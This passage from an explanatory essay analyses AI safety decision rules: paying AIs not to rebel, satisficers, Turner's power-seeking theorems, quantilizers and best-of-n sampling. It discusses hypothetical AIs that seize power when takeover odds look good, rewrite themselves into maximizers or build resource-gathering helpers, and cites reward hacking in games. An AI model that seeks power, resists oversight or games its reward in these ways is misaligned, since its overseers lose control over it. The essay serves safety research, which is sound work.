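However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that the developers will pay what they promise, and that it gets nothing if they don't or if its rebellion fails. The AI will cooperate in return for a payment of *x* dollars if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.50$$

The payment needed is about 394 dollars, equivalent to wages of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year. An AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about 3.94 million dollars, or roughly 1,000 dollars a day, which might still be affordable for a very capable system.

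Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal 10 dollars with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars. Thornley and MacAskill chose their main example to avoid this problem.

The AI in their example cooperates as long as it considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. Like the agent with a paperclip target, it rebels if its odds of success become good enough, and it might collect its wages until they do. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. They hope that earlier, weaker systems would accept payment to reveal any misalignment and work on safety research, so that developers could align the later ones.

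It is also unclear whether the training would work when it mattered. Developers can offer a model real gambles worth hundreds of dollars, and perhaps test it on gambles worth $100,000, but they can't safely give it a real chance to seize power. Thornley and MacAskill report early experiments in which risk aversion that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but answering a question about enormous stakes is very different from actually facing them.

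### Do limited tasks produce limited goals?

Bostrom's AI has exactly the goal its designers gave it. Developers of language models have less control, because they reward a model's behavior on many tasks and can't directly choose the motives that result. Most of these tasks are limited, such as answering a question or fixing a bug, so it seems natural to expect the model's goals to be limited too.

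*What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, a forum post from February 2026, describes three ways training might produce open-ended goals instead. Developers might train a model on tasks that have no natural end. They might also use a reward that keeps accumulating, as in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, where an AI went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Or training on limited tasks might produce a network with an open-ended goal that happens to earn high scores. This last route is very unlikely, according to the post, because such a goal would have to outlast the task and do better than simpler habits, and any penalty for wasted computation would count against it.

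The post also rejects the idea that doubt will turn a limited goal into an open-ended one, as it does for the broom. It argues that current models settle for good enough and don't seem to reason about removing the last bit of uncertainty. If so, this is good evidence that a capable system can be given a finite task without counting forever. But the post offers only a general impression of early 2026 models, with no measurements.

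One reply is that models stop mainly because of their weaknesses, such as losing track of what they are doing as a conversation gets longer, and that they might start to maximize if their abilities improved and their values stayed the same. This could explain why a model gives up on a long project, but it is less convincing for short tasks, where a model often stops even though it could easily check its answer again.

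Other replies suggested further routes. A model that learns from human writing might absorb human ambitions, including the wish to acquire resources, or might act out the role of an agent that has them. A user may also give a capable agent an ambitious, open-ended goal on purpose, such as making things great for humanity. This last route seems the most likely, since it needs no accident in training and there is obvious demand for such an agent.

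Another commenter thought it unnatural for a capable mind to have only narrow concerns. If people discovered that their world was a simulation, they would care whether anyone outside was about to switch off the computer, even though neither evolution nor experience had prepared them for this. The example shows that values can extend to situations far outside those that shaped them, but not that fixing bugs gives a model values as broad as those people get from an entire life.

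A trained AI may not have one overall goal, bounded or unbounded. In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, a "motivation" is any pattern that favors actions the AI expects to lead to a particular result. It can be as small as a tendency to make sure every opening bracket in code has a closing one. An AI could have thousands of these motivations without any long-term plan.

Even if training produces a goal with a ceiling, the goal may not have a time limit. A model rewarded for solving math problems might learn the goal of solving each problem by the end of the session, or just the goal of solving it. Both goals can lead to the same behavior and rewards during training, so the rewards alone may not favor the one with the deadline. The difference would matter once the model had memory that outlasted the session and tools it could use afterward, because checking its answer would still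 serve the goal without a deadline.

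## Agents that accept any plan above a threshold

A maximizer with a modest goal may go on checking its work forever, but a satisficer can stop because it accepts any plan whose expected score passes its threshold. Being able to stop may do little for safety, for two reasons. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program may turn itself into a maximizer. And according to a theorem by Alex Turner, satisficers tend to seek power even if they remain satisficers.

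### Turning into a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an AI whose target is an expected nine paperclips. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has built ten, it is content. It doesn't make more or recount the ones it has. But if the AI can modify itself, it has an easy way to reach the target, which is to become a maximizer and let the maximizer do the work. Armstrong's reason, in slightly different notation, is that

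$$E(U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}) \;\ge\; E(U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists})$$

Here *U* is the utility, such as the number of paperclips, and *E* is its expected value. A satisficer sometimes passes up the decision with the highest expected utility, so it does worse on average than a maximizer. Armstrong allows an exception for worlds where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. Otherwise, if making paperclips takes a complicated strategy and self-modification is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier. He concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have very carefully ruled this out.

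The inequality shows that a maximizer would do at least as well as a satisficer, but a satisficer doesn't aim to do as well as possible. Several readers pointed out that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. One of them, BruceyB, then gave an example in which an agent below its threshold has a reason to change.

Sally the Satisficer is on a game show, and her target is an expected nine paperclips. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her prospects are therefore

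$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 9 = 8.5$$

A maximizer would hold out for the ten:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = 9$$

Remaining a satisficer misses the target and becoming a maximizer meets it, so Sally rewrites herself.

Sally judges one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would decide to refuse the first prize. Armstrong took this to mean that satisficers who plan ahead in this way will often behave like maximizers. But that depends on the target. The best strategy available to Sally is worth exactly nine, so her threshold rules out every other strategy. With a target of 8.5, both strategies would pass and she would have no reason to change. The example is sound, but it shows what happens to a satisficer with an extremely ambitious target. Even then, Sally needs only a rule about refusing one prize, and becoming a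 maximizer in every part of her life is a far more drastic change than that requires.

### A threshold or a ceiling

Other readers thought Armstrong had described satisficers unfairly. They preferred to put the limit inside the utility function, so that Sally gets no value from paperclips beyond the ninth. Her expected utility is then 8.5 whether or not she holds out for the bigger prize, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself.

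Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, just one with a bounded utility function. He thought the remaining disagreement was about words, since both sides accepted that his kind of satisficer may become a maximizer and the other kind already is one. The choice between them still matters to a designer, because they fail in different ways:

| Situation | Threshold of nine *expected* paperclips | Utility that stops rising at nine paperclips |
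|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips | Acceptable, since the expected number is ten | Almost worthless |
| Becoming a paperclip maximizer before the game show | Meets the target | Gains nothing |
| Recounting nine finished paperclips | Unnecessary | Always slightly worthwhile |

Designers might try to keep the first kind of agent satisfied by requiring that its expected score never fall below the threshold once it gets there. According to one reply to Armstrong's critics, the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no bad news could lower its expected score.

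The most practical version of Armstrong's worry doesn't require an agent to modify itself. A commenter observed that a simple way to reach a target is often to build a helper that gathers resources as fast as it can. The helper will keep gathering them after the satisficer's target is met, unless someone has arranged for it to stop.

### Which acceptable plan?

By 2015 Armstrong had come to think that the main problem with satisficers was that nobody had defined what they do, rather than their incentive to become maximizers. The definition specifies only which plans are acceptable, although people imagine a satisficer making the least effort that reaches the target.

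He gave the example of an agent that can meet its target of one paperclip by pressing a button. It could press the button and stop, but it could also become a maximizer of almost anything, as long as the button still got pressed. It could write an enormous Harry Potter story and make people on Reddit devise creative ways to press the button, or send out another machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press it. All of these plans pass the threshold, so designers who want the agent to do the minimum have to define "minimum" and build it in.

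Herbert Simon's house seller has no such gap in her instructions. She takes the first acceptable offer, so the order in which buyers arrive determines which one she accepts. An AI that considered ordinary plans first and stopped at the first good one would similarly press the button, but most of its safety would come from the order of its search.

Another possible fix is to penalize the agent for the time and effort it uses. This makes it a maximizer again, with a strong preference for quick, easy plans. Such plans usually interfere less with the world than longer, harder ones, but not always. For example, the easiest way to free some space on a hospital's disk may be to delete the largest folder, whatever is in it.

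### The robot and the fruit

Turner's theorem fills the gap with chance. He presented the argument in 2021, and the full proofs appeared the following year in a paper by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their satisficer gives every acceptable option the same probability. If *X* is a set of options, such as all those that involve staying switched on, then

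$$P(\text{the agent picks from } X) = \frac{\text{number of acceptable options in } X}{\text{number of acceptable options in total}}$$

An option here is an outcome, or a gamble over several outcomes, that the agent is able to bring about.

Turner illustrates the idea with a robot choosing between an apple, a banana and a cherry. Suppose that the robot values one fruit at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0, and accepts anything worth at least 3. There are six ways to assign the values:

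| Apple | Banana | Cherry | A maximizer takes | Satisficer's chance of apple or banana | Satisficer's chance of cherry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Apple | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Banana | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Apple | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Banana | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry | 50% | 50% |

The maximizer picks from the larger set, apple or banana, in four rows and takes the cherry in two. The satisficer favors the larger set in two rows, is evenly split in the other four, and never favors the cherry.

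The average of the last column is one third, the same as the chance of picking the cherry at random. The maximizer also gets the cherry in a third of the rows, and a satisficer with any other threshold would have the same average as long as at least one fruit passed. If all six assignments are equally likely, no fruit has an advantage over another, so the agent is more likely to end up with one of the other two fruits than with the cherry.

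This becomes worrying when the larger set consists of outcomes that require power. In the Pac-Man version of the example, the smaller set contains one option, being eaten by a ghost straight away, and the larger set contains everything the player can reach only by staying alive. More generally, Turner thinks of the smaller set as what an agent can bring about without gaining power and the larger set as what it can bring about with power. The second set could be astronomically larger, in which case a satisficer that picks evenly from acceptable outcomes would nearly always pick one that requires power.

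### Retargetability

The theorem relies on retargetability, which means that someone can redirect an agent's decisions by changing a setting such as its utility function. A decision rule is retargetable from set *A* to set *B* if a single way of swapping the utilities around makes the agent favor *B* whenever it favored *A* before the swap. If *n* different swaps do this, and they never produce the same utility function twice, the rule is retargetable in *n* ways.

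The maximizing robot is retargetable from the cherry to the other fruit in two ways. If it values the cherry at 10, swapping the values of the cherry and the apple makes it take the apple, and swapping those of the cherry and the banana makes it take the banana. Applying both swaps to each of the two rows where the robot takes the cherry produces the four rows where it doesn't.

The general theorem uses the same counting. Write *u′* for any reordering of a utility function *u*. If a rule is retargetable from *A* to *B* in *n* ways, then

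$$\#\{u' : P(B \mid u') > P(A \mid u')\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{u' : P(B \mid u') < P(A \mid u')\}$$

The reorderings that favor the larger set outnumber those that favor the smaller set by at least *n* to 1. Ties count for neither side, so the result is weaker for satisficers than it may sound. In the fruit table, the satisficer meets the condition because two rows favor the larger set and none favor the smaller, but in most rows it is exactly as likely to take the cherry as the other fruit.

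*B* must also contain *copies* of *A*, not just more options than *A*. Copies are options that would look just like those in *A* if the outcomes swapped names. Suppose that the robot can have the cherry for certain, but can get the other fruit only through a raffle. One ticket gives a 70 percent chance of the apple and a 30 percent chance of the banana, and the other ticket reverses the odds. There are still two raffle options and only one cherry option. But if the three fruits are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximizer takes the cherry whenever it is worth 10 or 9, because the better ticket is then worth at most 7. The maximizer therefore chooses the smaller set in four of the six possible orders, and a satisficer with a threshold of 8 makes the same choices.

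This limits how far the theorem applies to takeovers. An attempt to seize power can fail, and people may then shut the AI down. Power may make far more outcomes available to an AI, but the theorem may not apply if the AI can't reach them as reliably as it can reach more modest ones.

### Rules that the theorem covers

The appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves the result for agents that:

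- choose the best option, or the worst;
- choose at random, but with exponentially higher chances for better options;
- draw a few options at random and take the best of them;
- choose evenly among the options above a threshold;
- choose from the top fraction of all options, as a quantilizer does if its base distribution treats every option alike.

A further theorem covers every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, whether the rule requires a high score, a low one or a score of exactly 1. Turner concluded that expected utility is a dangerous basis for decisions because an agent that relies on it is so easily directed toward the wrong goal, not because the agent tries too hard.

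This only partly contradicts the claim that danger comes from optimization. The satisficer in the theorem doesn't optimize its utility, but it can bring about whatever outcome it picks, like the skilled Pac-Man player given a random ending to reach.

The theorem also counts outcomes, and counting plans can give the opposite answer. Suppose 990 of 1,000 possible outcomes require power, the other 10 are harmless, and a satisficer finds half of each kind acceptable. If it picks uniformly at random from the acceptable outcomes, it chooses one that requires power 99 percent of the time. Now suppose a million plans lead to each harmless outcome but only ten lead to each outcome that requires power, because gaining power takes an unusual sequence of steps. If the satisficer keeps the same threshold but picks uniformly at random from the acceptable *plans*, its chance of choosing one that requires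 power falls to about 0.1 percent.

### Escape through biased choice

The theorem does not apply to an agent if something besides expected utility influences its choices. Turner and Tadepalli give the extreme example of a stubborn agent that picks the same option whatever its utility function. The theorem does not apply to Simon's seller either, because the order of the offers affects which one she takes. The proof for satisficers covers only those that are equally likely to pick any option above the threshold.

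Turner's more useful example is an AI that imitates people. It tends to do what people do, and people rarely try to take over the world. Changing a utility function can't redirect it, because it doesn't use one. But Turner points out that it can be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself.

Incompetence is another form of bias. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli then consider a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where the first room holds a key and the others hold a sword. If the trained player stays in the first room, the designers must have rewarded keys more than swords, and swapping the two rewards makes it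 leave to get the sword.

They speculate that learning algorithms become more impressive largely by becoming easier to redirect. People want an AI they can point at any task, and such an AI is easy to redirect almost by definition. In 2022 they thought training an agent on an ordinary task was safe only because agents could not yet learn the complicated steps to resist being switched off, and that protection weakens as agents improve.

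### Who shuffles the goals?

A claim about most reorderings of a utility function is a claim about possible goals. It becomes a prediction about AI systems only if training is about as likely to produce one of those goals as another.

Thorstad makes this objection to an earlier version of the theorem, which Turner and other colleagues proved for optimal agents. He expects much of his criticism to apply to later versions too. Suppose an agent values being shut down more than anything else. Most reorderings of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The reorderings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he added blackmail and murder to his options, most reorderings of his values would favor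 a crime, but he would be no more likely to have become a criminal.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) calls the underlying problem "designer neutrality". The theorems describe what might happen if designers used no judgment in choosing an AI's goals, so they show at most that designers should use judgment.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but it assumes that training works about as well as a decent upbringing. The theorem is more useful as a warning about what happens if training fails. If developers have little control over an AI's goal, a threshold won't make up for that lack of control if the AI is equally likely to choose any outcome that passes. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove anyone will build an unaligned AI that seeks power, and that they are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests.

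Thorstad's other main objection is to how the theorems count states. They usually represent being switched off as a single state in which nothing further can happen, which is why so few reward functions favor it. He imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most reward functions favor going there. Developers could then make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems absurd.

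A defender could say that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. The defender would do better to argue from the content of likely goals. An agent that wants paperclips cares about many differences in the outside world, but not about differences between sheep. This is plausible, but the argument then depends mostly on an assumption about what the agent wants.

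Thorstad also points out that "power" in these results only means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent that wants to save whales may seek power in this sense.

### What remains of default power-seeking

Tarsney starts from a similar symmetry and reaches a more favorable verdict. He represents complete ignorance about an AI's goals by treating every reassignment of utilities to outcomes as equally likely. He finds some truth in the idea that agents pursue power by default, but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, one option might bring an AI money and another access to secret information. The idea predicts more when the AI has a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney's results are about maximizers, so they don't directly show what a satisficer would do.

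Turner has conceded that designers don't assign a separate, arbitrary score to every possible state of the world. They base rewards on a few things they can measure, and then it matters a great deal whether those things earn or lose points. In one of his examples, a *Minecraft* agent's reward depends on how much iron and coal it has stored after two days. If either material earns points, a good enough training process will produce agents that stay alive to collect it, but if both lose points, agents have no such reason to survive.

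He has since become much more critical of this line of research. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly believed that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is to maximize reward. He now thinks that rewards adjust a network's behavioral tendencies during training, and that whether the network ends up with goals, and which ones, is a separate question. He also considers the counting arguments in two of his own papers irrelevant.

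He cites an example of how badly counting functions can predict the results of training. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, so a simple count suggests that the network should have memorized its examples without learning to add. It learned to add anyway. Training strongly favors some functions over others, while a simple count gives them all equal weight.

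The theorem still holds for the agents it describes, despite the example. When Turner announced the 2022 paper, he worried that it would encourage confused ideas about utility maximization, but he thought it informative about decision-makers that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds a plan produces. These include a satisficer that is equally likely to pick any acceptable outcome. A language model that settles on the first adequate plan it learned from people doesn't choose this way unless further training teaches it to search more widely.

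## The quantilizer: choosing at random from the better options

A satisficer's threshold rules out poor plans but doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent picks, and the agent may pick one that no person would consider. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better actions a person might take. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

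### How the guarantee works

The designers first choose a base distribution. For an agent that frees space on a hospital's disk, this might be the plans that experienced technicians would propose, each weighted by how likely a technician is to propose it. The agent ranks these plans by expected score, such as the amount of space freed. It keeps the top fraction *q* and draws one of these plans at random, with the same relative odds as before. If *q* is 1 percent, the agent chooses from the best 1 percent of technicians' plans. If *q* is 100 percent, it imitates technicians, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, but only over plans a technician might propose.

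Write γ(*a*) for the base probability of plan *a*. Leaving aside ties at the cutoff, the quantilizer's probabilities are

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, which is zero or more. The expected harm is then

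$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

Suppose one in a million of the technician's plans would destroy the patient records. With *q* at 1 percent, the quantilizer's chance of destroying them is at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The chance is that high only if all the destructive plans are in the top 1 percent. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always chooses the top-ranked plan, which could be a destructive one.

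The inequality holds for any kind of harm, so the designers don't need to know which plans are harmful, or even to have thought of the patient records. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee has to hold even if only one plan is harmful, so no plan's probability can exceed 1/*q* times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within those limits because it gives the top plan as much probability as it can, then the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

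In the invented power-grid example for Goldilocks' Law, a quantilizer with *q* at 50 percent would drop the mediocre half of the policies and choose the loophole twice in a million. Its average true reward would be 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the best KL penalty in that table.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on how safe the base is. If one technician's plan in a hundred destroyed the records, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent could destroy them every time. A base that gives every possible action equal probability is even worse. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules that are easy to retarget. Bensinger's lethal random plan for emulating a brain is in effect the choice of a quantilizer whose base is every plan anyone could write down. So a quantilizer's safety comes mostly from the people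 it imitates, with very little from the randomness.

In practice, the base distribution would probably be a language model's imperfect imitation of people, and a quantilizer can make the imitation's rare errors up to 1/*q* times as common.

The guarantee also covers only harms, not offsetting benefits. Suppose each technician's plan has an unmeasured effect that is equally likely to save the hospital 1,000 dollars or cost it 1,000. If the plans that free the most space all cost money, the quantilizer would lose 1,000 dollars every time, while imitating the technicians would break even on average. MIRI acknowledges this weakness, which appears when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

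MIRI acknowledges that repeated choices are another problem. If an agent quantilizes two steps separately with *q* at 1 percent, a particular pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as in the base. This matters when harm depends on the combination of actions, but not when the harm from each step simply adds up, because the total is then still at most 100 times the base's total.

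One example in the debate over quantilizers is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Each choice has a probability of one half in the base distribution, so the AI can make any single choice at most twice as likely. But suppose a computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the result as a program after a million minutes. The AI could write a dangerous program one trade at a time. The stock market example is far-fetched, but language models do write programs one small piece at a time. If a model chose each piece from the top 10 percent, each could become ten times as likely, and a particular sequence of six could become a million times as likely.

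The remedy is to quantilize once, over plans for the whole task. The designers must then trust the base distribution's plans, and the agent needs a way to judge them before acting on any.

They also have to choose *q*. Demski and Garrabrant describe one method, which is to estimate the score's average error across the base and divide it by the expected error considered acceptable. If the average error is 0.01 and an expected error of 0.5 is acceptable, *q* should be 2 percent. But nobody knows how to estimate the average error reliably, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering *q* may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizers whose reward signal may be false, leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

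### Experiments with human demonstrations

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when quantilizing is the best strategy and tested it on three games. He divided true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent is given, and a hidden one, which it must learn from human demonstrations. If the hidden reward is never positive and averages at least −*k* across the demonstrations, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its explicit reward minus *k*/*q*, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

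If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either full optimization or pure imitation has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee, for the same reason that the quantilizer in the hospital example could lose money. Because Carey's result covers benefits that the explicit reward leaves out, it makes quantilizers look less general than Taylor's inequality does.

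In each game, an agent that maximized the explicit reward found a way to cheat:

- In *Mountain Car*, a car between two hills should reach a finish line, but the agent earned points for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In *Hopper*, a simulated robot should hop forward, but the agent earned points for leaning forward, so it fell over.
- In *Video Pinball*, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

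Carey trained other networks to imitate the highest-scoring human games, with *q* as low as 1 percent. These quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three games. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation in *Hopper*, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is overstated.

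*Video Pinball* was the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee, and quantilizing did not help there. One likely reason is that Carey had only 380 human games of pinball, so the top 1 percent contained fewer than four. The theory also assumes that the agent samples from exactly the right distribution, but a network trained on so few games only approximates it.

### Picking the best of several answers

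Developers already use a method similar to the quantilizer, called best-of-*n* sampling. A language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The user can see a given answer only if the model writes it in at least one of the *n* attempts, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its chance in a single attempt. The expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of a single attempt, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* at 1/*n*.

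The two methods use this allowance differently. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), an answer at percentile *u* of the base becomes *n*·*u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely under best-of-*n*. That factor reaches *n* only at the very top, whereas a quantilizer raises everything above its cutoff by the full 1/*q*. For *n* = 100 and *q* = 1 percent, the formulas give:

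| | Best of 100 | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Most that any answer's probability can rise | 100 times | 100 times |
| Chance that the answer comes from the top 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Chance that it outscores a fresh answer from the base | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The quantilizer scores slightly higher than best-of-*n* under the same limit, as Taylor's optimality result implies. Best-of-*n* is easier to use, since approximating the quantilizer might require generating 10,000 answers, keeping the best 100 and picking one at random.

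Penalties for straying from a reference model have a similar effect. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that varying *n* at random in a particular way gives almost the same result as an ideal KL penalty. They assume that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which rules out the extreme scores that can defeat such a penalty. Aouad and colleagues also compared best-of-*n* with an idealized KL penalty and found nearly the same relationship between performance and the amount of training data for both, even when about a third of the human-style comparisons used to train the reward model were wrong.

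But a KL budget can make a large increase in risk look small. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the KL divergence from about 5 bits to 12, but makes the upper limit on expected harm 100 times higher.

### More samples, worse answers

As *n* increases, the answers often get better at first and then worse. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. With more answers to choose from, there is more likely to be one that the reward model scores far too highly.

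Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on questions with known answers. They also tested a remedy that they call caution. A second network learns to predict how the reward model internally represents typical answers. When its prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers that answer's score. Each cell below shows the highest accuracy at any *n*, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples:

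| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Accuracy fell sharply on BigBench-Hard, where choosing the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 produced almost no correct answers. Picking the most typical answer, regardless of the reward model's score, did best on two of the three tests. The second network had been trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so some of what it learned about typical answers carried over to other subjects. These results support staying close to the base when the proxy is poor, but they come from a small model and are weak evidence of how quickly the best current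 systems would deteriorate.

The same decline can happen with other reward models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-*n* can get worse once *n* passes a critical value, because the reward model's errors are concentrated among rare answers. They also show that, in the worst case, any method has an unavoidable loss that grows with the square root of how rare good answers are in the base's output, so if good answers are 100 times rarer, the loss is 10 times as large. Their own method penalizes large increases in an answer's probability and provably doesn't deteriorate as *n* grows. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative in practice, because it can reject unusual answers that really are better.

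Khalaf and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as *n* grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one experiment they made a proxy that was perfect for 95 percent of 60,000 answers, but in the top 5 percent higher scores meant lower quality. From about 50 samples onward, a gentler selection rule earned about 10 percent more true reward than taking the top answer. This is roughly as expected, since the top-scoring of 50 answers comes from that top 5 percent about 92 percent of the time.

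Skipping the top 5 percent would work even better in that experiment, but only because the researchers knew where the proxy failed. Their method for finding the best *n* needs some true scores for calibration. Developers can get those for mathematics questions, and perhaps from a more expensive judge for other tasks, but they can't safely collect examples of real catastrophes.

Taylor's bound barely applies to these experiments, because it protects against rare disasters, not common mistakes. If a fifth of the base model's answers are wrong, the bound allows an error rate up to *n* times as high, so once *n* reaches 5, every answer could be wrong.

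### Ambitious tasks need a small *q*

For harm that is rare in the base, the question is how much a quantilizer can achieve before its guarantee runs out. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one plan in a million is catastrophic:

| *q* | Average score, in standard deviations above the base's average | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
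| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 4.9 | 100% |

Narrowing the choice from the top 10 percent of plans to the top 1 percent raises the average quality of the chosen plan by almost a full standard deviation. Each further tenfold narrowing adds less, while every such narrowing makes the limit on risk ten times looser. This favors modest selection for tasks that people already do fairly well. For example, the top 1 percent of technicians' plans for tidying a disk probably includes an unusually good one.

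Emulating a brain is different, because almost none of the plans in a human base would succeed. If one in a billion does, *q* has to be about one in a billion to make success likely, and the guarantee then limits expected harm only to a billion times the base's. The chosen plan might still be harmless. In the toy calculation about brain scans, a quantilizer that picks from the 1 percent of plans that achieve the modest goal has a 0.1 percent chance of picking a dangerous one, although the bound allows 10 percent. The successful plans of careful engineers might similarly be much safer than the bound suggests. But the designers would need separate evidence of this, which the quantilizer was meant to make unnecessary.

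One critic argued that a quantilizer is little more than a perfect optimizer with a limit on how much it can write. Imagine a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base. About one in a hundred belongs to the top 1 percent, so an optimizer that can only announce a number up to a few hundred can nearly always point to one of them. In general, an optimizer needs about log₂(1/*q*) bits to do as well as a quantilizer:

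- about 7 bits for a *q* of 1 percent;
- about 20 bits for one in a million;
- about 30 bits for one in a billion.

The comparison also works in the other direction if the base favors short computer programs. The best program of *n* bits then makes up a large enough share of the base that a quantilizer with *q* near 2<sup>−*n*</sup> does at least as well. The critic judged quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and had not been satisfied.

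The mathematics is sound, but it compares the two agents' scores, not the harm they do. An optimizer that can write any 30-bit program might find one that does something terrible, and would then choose it every time. If the list contains only plans that technicians would propose, the same 30 bits select one of those. The comparison still helps show what *q* means. At 1 percent, selection contributes less information than seven yes-or-no answers, and the base supplies the rest of the plan. At one in a billion, selection has far more influence, so the designers' trust in the base counts for less.

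### Building other agents

Armstrong's worry about satisficers also applies to quantilizers. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself, or to build agents that are quantilizers. MIRI answers that the base can discourage this. Handing a task to a maximizer is an excellent way to reach a threshold, but if people hardly ever do it, a quantilizer will hardly ever do it either.

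That answer was more convincing in 2016 than it is now that people routinely hand work to AI agents. If one in every 1,000 technicians' plans delegates the job to a powerful agent, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 percent might delegate every time, and the guarantee would cover only as much of that agent's harm as the designers had counted in the base. The designers could remove such plans from the base, but they would have to think of it, and the quantilizer might then be unable to do work that depends on other software.

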